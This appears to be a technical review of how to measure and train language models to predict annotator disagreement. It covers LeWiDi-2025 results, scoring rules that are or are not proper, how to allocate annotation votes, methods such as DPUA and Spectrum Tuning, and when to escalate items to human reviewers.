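| Inference (*VariErr NLI*) | 4 | one or more of three | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.595 | 0.233 |

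The baseline gives every item the most common distribution in the training data. The scores can't be compared across data sets, partly because a longer scale allows larger Wasserstein distances. On irony, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's was off by 26.

Individual votes on irony were even harder to predict. Always giving the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and only the winning system, with an error rate of 28.9%, did significantly better.

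That system, Opt-ICL by Sorensen and Choi, also came first overall in both tasks. It is a language model trained on more than 40 data sets with human disagreement and then on the competition data. Its prompt includes as many of an annotator's past labels as will fit. The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then added up the predictions to get a distribution.

*Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) uses entropy to predict how annotators divide on the inference items, rather than for its usual purpose of flagging answers that may be wrong. A small Llama 3 model writes explanations for each of the three labels, including labels it might never have chosen. The system computes the semantic entropy of these explanations for every combination of labels, which gives seven scores. A trained network then predicts the votes from these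 scores and an encoding of the text.

The system scored 0.31 and tied for first place because its gap to the 0.233 in the table was not statistically significant. Without semantic entropy, its distance on the development items rose from 0.37 to 0.54, so the entropy scores carry information about the votes once a network is trained to use them. The test result is harder to interpret because Staliūnaitė and Vlachos trained the text encoder on all of ChaosNLI, which contains the competition's inference items with a hundred crowd votes each, and they don't mention removing those items. The version without the encoder did best on the development items, so the benefit of entropy there doesn't depend on the overlap. They also describe the target as the share of annotators who accepted a label in the second round of *VariErr NLI*, while the organisers say they used the first round.

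### What five votes show

Suppose votes are drawn independently from an evenly split population. Five votes will split three to two 62.5% of the time, four to one 31% of the time and be unanimous 6% of the time. The average majority share is 0.69, so people appear to agree more than they do. A model that predicts the true share of 0.5 misses the observed share by 0.19 on average.

| Votes per item | Average majority share if people are evenly split | Exact model's error, true share 0.5 | True share 0.75 | True share 0.9 |
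|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Manhattan distance doubles these errors. If at least one person in ten would dissent on every irony item, a model that predicted every true share exactly would score between 0.24 and 0.38 against five votes. The winning score of 0.422 may therefore be much closer to the best attainable score than to the baseline. The exact best score is unknown because people probably all agree on some items, and a perfect model would score close to zero on those.

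A system given the annotators' identities can go below this floor. All the annotators in the test data also appear in the training data, and the same four people labelled every paraphrase and inference item. A system can do well on those items by learning the four people's habits, which may be a poor guide to how a wider public would divide. The organisers list the lack of unseen annotators as a limitation.

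Few votes also make it hard to pick out contested items. Five annotators will be unanimous 24% of the time even when a quarter of the population would dissent, and they will split three to two 8% of the time when only a tenth would. In a collection where most texts are fairly clear, many three-to-two splits will therefore come from clear texts whose five annotators happened to include two dissenters. This helps explain why some items that Nie and colleagues selected for ChaosNLI because of split votes showed almost no disagreement once a hundred new people had voted.

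Having few votes per item also lowers correlations. Ni and colleagues measured variance correlation. If true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that predicts every share exactly has a variance correlation of only 0.60 with five votes per item, and 0.45 with three. The best language model in their study reached 0.46. Some of the shortfall they attribute to the models must come from the votes, although how much depends on how the true shares are spread.

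Counting the pairs of annotators who disagree avoids the bias. Five votes make ten pairs, of which six disagree in a three-to-two split, four in a four-to-one split and none in a unanimous vote. For an evenly split population, the average share of pairs that disagree is exactly half, which is the true chance that two people disagree. The estimate for a single item is still noisy, but the average over many items is right.

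### Which measures favour the true share

A noisy target would be a smaller problem if the true share still had the best expected score. With absolute distance it doesn't.

Suppose 70% of people would call a reply sarcastic, but the test data hold only one vote, and models are scored by absolute error. A model that predicts the true share, 0.7, has an error of 0.3 if the vote is yes and 0.7 if it is no, or 0.42 on average. A model that predicts 1.0 has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.30, so it scores better. With five votes, the best prediction is 0.8, with an average error of 0.167, compared with 0.173 for the true share. This happens because average absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible outcomes, and the median number of yes votes out of five is four.

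Squared error is lowest at the mean, which is the true share however many people vote. With prediction r, true share p and n votes, the expected squared error is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) / n

and the second term doesn't depend on the prediction.

The table compares five measures for a true share of 0.7. KL divergence here is taken from the votes to the prediction. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, one from the votes and one from the prediction, each to the midpoint between them.

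| Measure | Best prediction against one vote | Best prediction against five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Squared error | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Only squared error and KL divergence are proper scoring rules when the target is a sample of votes. Baan and colleagues' claim that their distribution error, an absolute distance, is also proper holds only if the target is the human label distribution itself. Against a sample, the prediction that scores best on a two-label item can be off by up to about 0.7 votes, because absolute distance rewards predicting the median vote count instead of the mean. This gap is less than one percentage point with the hundred votes per item in ChaosNLI, so their results still hold, but it can be nearly 13 points with five votes.

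When the true share is above 87%, predicting that everyone agrees gives the lowest expected absolute error against five votes. If the true share is 90% on half the items in a test set and 70% on the rest, a model that predicts these shares exactly has a mean absolute error of 0.145 against five votes. A model that overstates agreement by ten percentage points on every item has a lower error, 0.134. The exact model has the lower mean squared error, 0.030 compared with 0.040.

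Wasserstein distance has the same fault because, on a rating scale, it equals the sum of absolute differences between cumulative shares (the share of ratings at 1, at 2 or below, and so on). Squaring those differences before adding them would give a proper score that still accounts for the order of the ratings.

Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, which is proper. The organisers dropped it because earlier work had found that it has counterintuitive properties, and they consider the new distances more intuitive and robust. The new distances are easier to interpret because a perfect match scores zero, while the cross-entropy of a perfect match is the entropy of the votes. But they are not proper, and the competition uses them on data sets where most items have four to six votes.

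At least one team trained directly on the new measure. In *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), whose system tied for first on irony, compared three training losses. Absolute error gave a Manhattan distance 0.034 lower than cross-entropy did, and KL divergence did much worse than either. Huang and colleagues conclude that absolute error is a more faithful training signal when annotators disagree. But a model trained on a measure should do well on it, and the lower distance could partly come from understating disagreement. The gap between KL divergence and cross-entropy probably comes from the implementation, because the two losses differ only by a constant when computed from the same vote shares and so should train the same model.

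Lu and colleagues also reward their model based on its absolute error against the votes of three to six people, which gives it the same incentive to overstate agreement.

A single vote can dominate the average KL divergence. If one annotator in five picks a label to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 0.88 nats, compared with 0.04 if the model had given that label a probability of 0.1. The corresponding squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01. Squared error is therefore less sensitive to careless votes, while KL divergence suits cases where it matters that a model never rules out a reading some people hold.

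With two or more votes per item, one can also remove the noise from squared error. If s is the observed share, averaging

(r − s)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

over items estimates the model's own squared error. For a model that correctly predicts 0.5 on an evenly split item, the formula gives −0.05 when the votes are three to two, 0.05 when they are four to one and 0.25 when they are unanimous. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these average zero. Absolute distance has no correction this simple.

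A model can also predict the vote count instead of the share. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) scores the predicted probability of every possible count by log loss, which is proper for counts of any size. This score also tests how sure a model is of the share. Suppose two models both expect a share of 60%. If one is certain of that share, it gives an 8% chance that all five annotators choose the label. If the other assigns equal probability to shares of 90% and 30%, it gives a 30% chance.

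### More items or more votes per item

A project that can pay for 10,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 10,000 items, five on each of 2,000, or a hundred on each of 100.

Wen and colleagues measured how quickly extra votes lose value. They used three collections of emotion labels in dialogue, each with three annotators per turn, and predicted one annotator's label with none, one or two of the others visible. In IEMOCAP, the first visible vote lowered log loss by 0.583 and the second by another 0.221. The reductions were 0.578 and 0.184 in M3ED, and 0.180 and 0.069 in EmoWOZ. If each vote on an item adds less than the one before, the next vote should go wherever it adds most, so similar items should all get one vote before any gets two. Choosing which items got extra votes beat spreading votes evenly only in collections where the value of a vote was predictable, and it brought no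 improvement in EmoWOZ.

Results for comparing two models suggest the opposite. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real votes to simulate a group of annotators, a model that answers as people do, and a second model with 30% of its answers scrambled. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed for a significance test to distinguish the models. The table shows that number, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

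| Measure | Chatbot safety, same raters on all items | Toxic comments, same raters within a batch | Toxic comments, raters treated as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of vote shares | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (20) | 500 (9) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) |
| Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 (40) | 2,500 (1) | 500 (1) |

The last two columns use the same comments. When the simulation accounts for one person rating many comments, accuracy requires five times as many ratings. A harsh rater shifts the votes on every item in the batch, and adding more items from the same batch doesn't cancel that out. The calculations above assume independent votes, so they are optimistic for most real data.

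Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but two features of the simulation favour that result. Each simulated model gives as many sampled answers per item as there are raters, so adding raters also measures the models more precisely. A real model that outputs a probability doesn't need repeated sampling. The scrambled answers are also spread at random over the items, which makes the second model worse everywhere. In the top left cell, ten conversations with a hundred ratings each are enough to detect the difference, but ten would be far too few to compare two real models that fail on different kinds of text.

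Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree*, using simpler simulations, that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every data set for at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. The trade-off between more items and more ratings per item depended on the measure, and measures sensitive to the whole distribution gained most from extra ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest total number of ratings that was enough for absolute error used 50 or 100 ratings per item on six of seven data sets, and one rating per item on the seventh.

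*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, reports that in studies that rank systems by human ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test large groups of raters.

A short calculation explains much of the conflict. Suppose the aim is an average over items, such as a system's mean rating. With a total of B independent votes, K on each item, the variance of that average is

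(K × variance between items + variance between votes on an item) / B

This is smallest when K is 1, because a new item brings a new vote as well as a new text. The same holds for comparing two models by squared error. If the models predict r₁ and r₂ and the observed share is s, the difference between their errors is

(r₁ − s)² − (r₂ − s)² = (r₁ − r₂)(r₁ + r₂ − 2s)

The vote share appears only once and is not squared, so a single vote gives the right difference on average. KL divergence has the same property. The most efficient way to compare models that output probabilities is therefore to use a proper score with one vote on each of many items, provided that new items are cheap and each person rates only a few. Absolute distance requires many votes per item because having few votes biases the comparison, and adding items makes the result more precise without removing the bias.

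Finding out which texts divide people, or how far a model is from them on a particular text, still takes many votes per item. The noise in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for estimates of how polarised annotators are, which improve little beyond about 20 annotators per item. A project with 10,000 votes could get both kinds of information by collecting 20 votes on each of 100 randomly chosen items and one vote on each of 8,000 others.

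## Training a model to state how divided people are

Language models are poor at estimating how people divide over a text unless they are trained for it, so several groups have trained models to do it. Lu and colleagues argued that correctness-based measures are poorly suited to subjective tasks, and they based a training method on that argument, called Disagreement Perception and Uncertainty Alignment (DPUA).

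Lu and colleagues begin their argument with ordinary training, which shows a model only the majority label. If five annotators split three to two on one text and all agree on another, the model is trained to give the same output for both, and a model that learns this well will be equally sure of both. Lu and colleagues think researchers can't simply reuse existing uncertainty methods to fix this, because those methods were developed to predict mistakes.

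Some of Lu and colleagues' results support the argument. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 on sarcasm from 49% to 56%, but its stated confidence moved further from the votes. Without any training, Llama 3.1 picked the majority label more often than Qwen did, yet its probabilities correlated less with the vote shares (0.20 versus 0.34). But they didn't test semantic entropy, token probabilities or temperature scaling, so their experiments don't show how badly those methods do here.

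### How the training works

In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" to someone walking into a room and gets the reply "HELLOOOOO STEVE!" Sixty per cent of annotators called the reply sarcastic. Before training, Qwen also labelled it sarcastic, with a confidence of 0.88. After DPUA, it gave the same label with a confidence of 0.64 and added that some people might hear only playful excitement.

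The model learns to output a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The rationale should justify the label and point out anything in the text that might divide readers. None of the data sets came with rationales, so GPT-4o wrote reference ones from each text, its majority label and its vote shares.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate these reference outputs. If A is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, the loss for one text is

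loss = (A − 0.4) × label loss + 0.1 × (1.1 − A) × rationale loss + confidence loss

When people agree unanimously on a text, the label has a weight of 0.6 and the rationale has a weight of 0.01. When they split three to two, the weights are 0.2 and 0.05. The confidence always has a weight of 1. The model therefore learns labels mainly from texts people agree on, and reasons for disagreement mainly from texts that divide them.

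Imitation is a crude way to learn a number because it ignores how close a wrong answer is. If the reference value is 0.6, putting probability on 0.7 counts as no better than putting it on 0.9. The next phase uses reinforcement learning to reward near misses. The model writes several answers to each text, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

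For part of the reward, GPT-4o-mini compares the model's rationale with the reference and rates the justification and the reasons for disagreement separately on a three-point scale. The justification makes up 86% of this score when the vote on a text is unanimous, and the reasons for disagreement make up 71% when the vote splits three to two. The rest of the reward is 1 minus the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares.

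The table applies this closeness reward to a 60/40 item such as the reply to Steve. The last column instead uses a correctness-based reward described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026). It gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Here the majority label counts as correct.

| Model's answer | Closeness to the votes | Correctness-based reward |
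|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Sarcastic, 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Not sarcastic, 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.41 |
| Not sarcastic, 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.90 |

The two rewards rank the top two answers differently, and the closeness reward scores a hedged minority label higher than a confident majority label. But when everyone agrees on a text's label, a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.95 with the right label and 0.05 with the wrong one, so training still strongly rewards correct labels in clear cases.

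The model's rationale matters about as much as its stated confidence. On an item where people split 60/40, moving up one step on the judge's scale for the reasons for disagreement is worth 0.36, slightly more than lowering the confidence from 0.95 to the ideal 0.60.

### Results on sarcasm, emotions and offensive tweets

Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on three data sets with yes-or-no labels. These included 2,594 GoEmotions comments, each judged positive or negative by three to five people, and 9,649 tweets from the *Agreeing to Disagree* collection, each with five votes on whether it was offensive.

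The 5,912 sarcasm items come from *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024). Jang and Frassinelli asked people to reply to invented situations and asked others to rate the sarcasm of the replies from 1 to 6. To get two classes, they counted ratings of "somewhat" and above as sarcastic. Under that rule, two people who choose the neighbouring ratings "not so much" and "somewhat" disagree as much as two people at opposite ends of the scale. Nearly three quarters of the replies had only four raters, so their vote shares must be multiples of a quarter.

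The table gives the mean distance between the models' probabilities and the vote shares.

| Training | Sarcasm, Qwen | Sarcasm, Llama | Emotions, Qwen | Emotions, Llama | Offensive, Qwen | Offensive, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.316 |
| Majority labels | 0.216 | 0.313 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.240 |
| Majority labels, then accuracy reward | 0.218 | 0.299 | 0.247 | 0.211 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
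| Labels, rationales and confidence | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.173 | 0.193 |
| The same, then accuracy reward | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.182 |
| Full DPUA | 0.146 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.169 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a confidence and a rationale to the fine-tuning examples. This reduced Qwen's error on sarcasm from 0.216 to 0.158, which is 84% of the total improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. That share was 90% or more for Llama on sarcasm and for both models on emotions, and about 65% on offensive tweets. Lu and colleagues always added the confidence and the rationale together, so it is unclear whether the confidence alone would have worked as well.

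Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the simple change lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points, while the full method raised it by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. These results are averages over three runs, and Lu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

The results for offensive tweets probably contain a copying error. After training with the accuracy reward, Qwen and Llama have the same error (0.2022) and the same correlation with the votes (0.6077) to four decimal places.

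### Removing parts of the method

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of DPUA and retrained Qwen on sarcasm and offensive tweets. They report the full method's percentage improvement over each variant, from which one can work out that variant's correlation with the vote shares.

| Variant | Sarcasm | Offensive tweets | Row of the main results with nearly the same correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
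| Full DPUA | 0.705 | 0.749 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in the first phase | 0.611 | 0.627 | Majority labels (0.611, 0.627) |
| No weighting by agreement | 0.663 | 0.659 | Labels, rationales and confidence (0.663, 0.671) |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.670 | 0.713 | The same, then accuracy reward (0.670, 0.713) |

Taken at face value, the first phase matters most. Dropping either half of the reward also made the results worse.

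But five of the six correlations for the reduced variants match those of models in the main results that were trained differently. For example, the variant in the second row went through DPUA's reinforcement learning, yet its correlations equal those of a model that had none. The F1 scores don't match in the same way, so these can't simply be the same models relabeled. Until someone explains the overlap, the ablations are weak evidence about which parts of DPUA are needed.

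### Moving to another task

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen on one data set and tested it on another to see whether the skill carried over. Training on emotions reduced the error on sarcasm from 0.423 to 0.301, and training on offensive tweets reduced it to 0.265. The error on offensive tweets fell from 0.269 to 0.244 after training on emotions and to 0.228 after training on sarcasm.

After DPUA training on offensive tweets, the correlation with the votes on sarcasm rose only from 0.344 to 0.348. After training on sarcasm, the correlation on offensive tweets fell from 0.577 to 0.532. The models seem to have learned to state less extreme probabilities, and perhaps to say "no" more often, but not to recognize which unfamiliar texts divide people. The 75% accuracy on sarcasm after training on offensive tweets is no better than always answering "not sarcastic".

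### How much the low errors prove

A model can get closer to the votes just by stating lower confidence on every item. Lu and colleagues include no baseline that always states the same confidence, but one can estimate its score on offensive tweets. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes an earlier edition of the LeWiDi competition, reports that annotators split three to two on almost 30% of these tweets and four to one on almost another 30%. Suppose a model picks the majority label on 65% of the three-to-two tweets, 85% of the four-to-one tweets and 96% of the unanimous ones. Its overall accuracy is then 83%, about the same as DPUA's.

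This model's error would be 0.24 if it always claimed certainty and 0.20 if it always stated a confidence of 0.8. DPUA's errors of 0.160 and 0.169 are lower, so it has probably learned something about which tweets are contested. But Llama's error of 0.193 after confidence training is barely better than it would get by always stating the same confidence.

The correlation is even less informative. It compares the probability of "offensive" with the share of people who chose "offensive", so a model can score well just by predicting the majority label. The constant-confidence model would have a correlation of about 0.69 if 31% of the tweets in each group were offensive by majority vote, as in the whole data set. DPUA reached 0.749 with Qwen and 0.722 with Llama. The variance correlation that Ni and colleagues use would better test whether a model can identify the texts that divide people.

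The remaining error could be largely noise in the votes. Even a model that knew every true share would be off by 0.12 to 0.19 on average when compared with five votes, wherever at least one person in ten would dissent. DPUA's errors lie between 0.126 and 0.169. A model can also lower its absolute error by overstating agreement when votes are few, by 0.011 in the earlier example with true shares of 90% and 70%. The full method's advantage over confidence training is 0.006 to 0.025, so it may partly come from this bias.

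A different weakness is that the rationales may misstate why people disagreed. GPT-4o knew how people had voted when it wrote the references, so it could always supply a reason for a split, even when the text was clear and two annotators had been careless. Lu and colleagues checked 500 of these rationales and found most of them plausible. Two people also rated 300 rationales from Qwen on how well they reflected ambiguity, and the average rose from 2.85 out of 5 before training to 3.99 after DPUA. But nobody asked the original annotators why they had voted as they did, so neither check could confirm the reasons given.

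### Simpler training on the votes

Lu and colleagues did not compare DPUA with its most obvious competitor, which is to train the probabilities of the two label tokens directly on the vote shares, with no rationale, judge or stated number. They could have done this because both models are open. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this kind of training on the grounds that a classifier already outputs a distribution and so should be trained on one. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 comparison in which two simple methods, training on the vote shares and treating each annotator's label as a separate example, beat more complex ones.

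Unless the user wants the written rationale itself, DPUA would need to beat a baseline like these, or like the small classifiers Ni and colleagues trained on vote shares, to justify its extra steps.

### Rewarding a whole distribution

Wu and colleagues have better data for judging this kind of training, because ChaosNLI has a hundred votes per item. Their model states a probability for each label, and its reward is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between those probabilities and the votes. Training lowered the distance from 0.375 to 0.181. Two panels of a hundred people differ by only 0.06 to 0.07, so much of the 0.181 must be the model's error.

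Earlier systems were already about as close. On the SNLI pairs, a 2022 system had a distance of 0.181, compared with 0.191 for the new method, but the comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differed.

Wu and colleagues also multiply each reward by the entropy of the votes so that divided items count for more. By their own formulas, this should have almost no effect. The training algorithm subtracts an item's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of its rewards, so a factor shared by all answers to the item cancels out. The exception is a unanimous item, where the factor is zero and the model learns nothing. With the multiplier, the reported distance fell from 0.192 to 0.181 on ChaosNLI but rose from 0.449 to 0.465 on GoEmotions. Chance differences between training runs could explain both results.

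Puri and colleagues train a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence, but they still score every answer as right or wrong. On a medical data set where several diagnoses can be valid, the model's sets of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. However, its single answers were correct less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

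One could adapt their reward to votes by treating one random annotator's label as the right answer. If the model had to list both "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", exactly one of its answers would always be right, so only its confidences would affect the reward. Because the penalty is a squared error, the best confidence for each label would be the true share of people who choose it, even with only one vote per item.

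### Learning from individual answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on individual answers without computing vote shares. Each training example describes a task and then lists answers from one source in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. If people answer the same kind of question differently, the model predicts best by matching how often each answer occurs. The collection covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including some tasks kept for testing.

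The evaluation covered three models on seven unseen data sets, most of them about human opinions or judgements. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true answer distributions.

| Model | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Base model, before instruction training | 0.083 |
| Instruction-trained model | 0.228 |
| Base model after Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |
| Instruction-trained model after Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

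Ordinary instruction training made the models much worse at matching people, and Spectrum Tuning reversed this. Its improvement over the base models was smaller. It beat them in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Lu and colleagues started DPUA from instruction-trained models and have no results for base models, so some of what DPUA appears to teach may be knowledge the models had before instruction training made their answers too certain.

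Broad training of this kind helped little on sarcasm. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) removed parts of their winning system and tested it on the corpus Lu and colleagues used, but with the original six-point ratings. The system's Wasserstein distance was 0.746 with Spectrum Tuning and 0.749 without it. The distance rose to 0.963 without fine-tuning on the sarcasm data, and to 0.851 when the model was given only one past rating per person instead of about 29. Spectrum Tuning did help on irony, where it lowered the Manhattan distance from 0.450 to 0.422.

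### One number for two kinds of uncertainty

DPUA's confidence is also its estimate of the vote share, so it can't show how uncertain that estimate is. A model may state 0.6 whether it is certain of a 60/40 split or completely unsure how people would vote. This matters most for unfamiliar texts, where the transfer results suggest that the model becomes more cautious without learning what people disagree about.

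Models that give better vote shares still need a separate estimate of error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues studied error prediction in two Spectrum-tuned models and found these models' mistakes only marginally easier to predict than those of the ordinary versions. Adding an ambiguity score still helped predict errors in both models.

A reward could cover both kinds of uncertainty if the model had to state a probability for every possible vote count. Wen and colleagues already score such probabilities by log loss.

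## When a model should abstain or ask for human ratings

A content moderation system that is unsure about a post can pass it to a person. This makes sense if the model is probably wrong, but if readers are divided, one more person's opinion won't settle the disagreement. The same choice comes up with LLM judges, language models that rate other models' outputs in place of human raters.

### Two posts at 0.6

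Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 on two posts. The first uses slang the model has rarely seen, and nobody has rated it. The second has been rated by 95 readers, 57 for "offensive" and 38 against. Lail's *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) found that a recent model's predictions on ChaosNLI were worth about five votes. At that weight, the 0.6 rests on the equivalent of five votes for the first post and 100 for the second.

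The table describes the unknown share of readers with a beta distribution, a standard way to turn vote counts into a belief about a share. "Majority" here means a majority of all readers, not only those who voted.

| | Unfamiliar post | Known 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share after one more vote | 0.50 or 0.67 | 0.59 or 0.60 |
| Chance that "offensive" is the majority label | 69% | 98% |
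| Chance of picking the majority label after five more votes | 79% | 98% |
| Chance that a single reviewer picks the majority label | 69% | 60% |

The unfamiliar post should go to several people. A single reviewer would do no better than the model, but five votes would help.

The divided post doesn't need more votes, because the estimate would stay above one half even if the next five readers all said "not offensive". The site can already apply its rule, whether it removes posts that most readers find offensive or adds a warning when a third of readers object. A decision based on the existing votes almost certainly matches the majority, while a single reviewer's decision would match it only 60% of the time. If the site has no rule for posts that divide readers 60/40, it needs to write one.

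### Which items to send for labels

Lail's method is designed to tell such items apart. It starts with a judge's predicted vote shares and counts them as a certain number of votes. A regression fitted to labels already collected estimates that number from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones. The method then adds any real votes. It splits the entropy of the combined estimate into two parts, as Ahdritz and colleagues do, and the epistemic part is the information one more label would give about the true shares.

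If error is squared, the value of one more label is

G / (n + 1)²

where n is the total evidence in votes and G is the chance that two random annotators disagree under the current estimate. G is 0.48 for both posts. One vote is therefore worth 0.013 on the unfamiliar post and 0.00005 on the divided one, a ratio of about 280, while their entropy is the same.

Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, which ranged from uninformative to nearly complete, and predicted how often each face would come up. The epistemic estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true entropy. The aleatoric estimate correlated at −0.12 and 0.45 with the same two quantities. The model's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it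 was good enough for almost perfect predictions.

The second test used ChaosNLI. Lail revealed between zero and ten votes per item, picked a tenth of the items for further labels, and measured how much closer those labels brought the estimates to votes held back for scoring.

| How items were picked | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
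| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

The epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than the entropy ranking, which did no better than chance. It would have taken about 560 randomly picked items to remove as much error as the epistemic ranking did with 311.

But labelling the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, and it needs no model. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts, which Lail had deliberately made unequal. In a simulation where all items had equal evidence, the advantage over entropy disappeared. The 83% also comes from one of several exploratory comparisons. In the planned main comparison, ranking items by the formula above removed 12.7 units, and the uncertainty interval for its advantage over entropy included zero. ChaosNLI's votes come from crowd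 workers, so the reduction in expert labels is still hypothetical.

### Abstaining when the model is far from the crowd

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier attempt to use annotators' judgments to decide when a model should abstain. It trains RoBERTa on majority labels and a second model to predict how people would vote, and it abstains when RoBERTa's label distribution is far from the predicted votes. For hate speech, the second model combines small networks, each trained on the labels of one annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. For natural language inference, it learns directly from the votes in ChaosNLI.

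On 312 ChaosNLI pairs, Khurana and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 0.858 averaged over all levels of abstention, compared with 0.811 for abstaining whenever RoBERTa's confidence was low. If 90% of the answers had to be right, their method could answer 36% of the items instead of 8%. The two methods did about equally well on hate speech from the same sources as the training data (0.929 and 0.930). On HateCheck, a set of test sentences that neither was trained on, their method scored 0.726 and the confidence-based one 0.570. Khurana and colleagues report the combination of annotators and distance measure that worked best on each unseen set, so the gains there are probably somewhat inflated.

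A model that gives 0.6 to the divided post is at distance zero from the crowd, so a system using distance alone would let it answer. But the best version on ChaosNLI adds the model's entropy to the distance, which makes the system abstain when the model and the crowd are both divided. Khurana and colleagues count an answer as right if it matches the data set's label, and answers to divided items often don't match it. Abstaining on these items therefore improves the score, even when the model has predicted the division correctly.

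### When someone has to decide

A post either stays up or comes down, and a site may reasonably adopt the majority view of a panel as its rule. The site then needs the model to estimate the chance that its label matches that majority. A good correctness-based score would be 0.69 for the unfamiliar post and 0.98 for the divided one, so the site would correctly send the unfamiliar post to reviewers. The problem arises when the site also uses the vote share, 0.6, as this score.

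*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses such a score to decide when to accept a model's rating. The user chooses a target rate of agreement with people, and the method uses 500 labelled examples to set the confidence threshold. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85%, a chain of three models, starting with the cheapest, rated 63% of the comparisons. It met the target in 91% of runs, in line with the 90% the method is designed to guarantee.

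These data have one human label per comparison, so the guarantee is about agreement with a sampled label. When raters split 60/40 on an item, no answer can agree with more than 60% of them, so a system that guarantees 85% agreement has to skip many such items. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new ratings per item, the majority share averaged 81.5% on skipped items and 90.2% on the rest. If the goal is to match the majority label, the system could probably have safely rated some of the items it skipped.

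To compute the confidence score, the method shows the judge model examples of how one person rated earlier items, repeats this for five people, and averages the results. On one data set, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement remained when the examples had random labels (0.113), so imitating particular people contributed little.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that uses token probabilities, stated confidence and two warning codes to predict whether a language model's content moderation label is wrong. On a test set of about 900 text judgements, 150 of them wrong, its AUROC for GPT-4o mini was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best simple score. It sent 148 items to reviewers instead of 331, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38. On short videos the gains were smaller, and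 for some models there were none.

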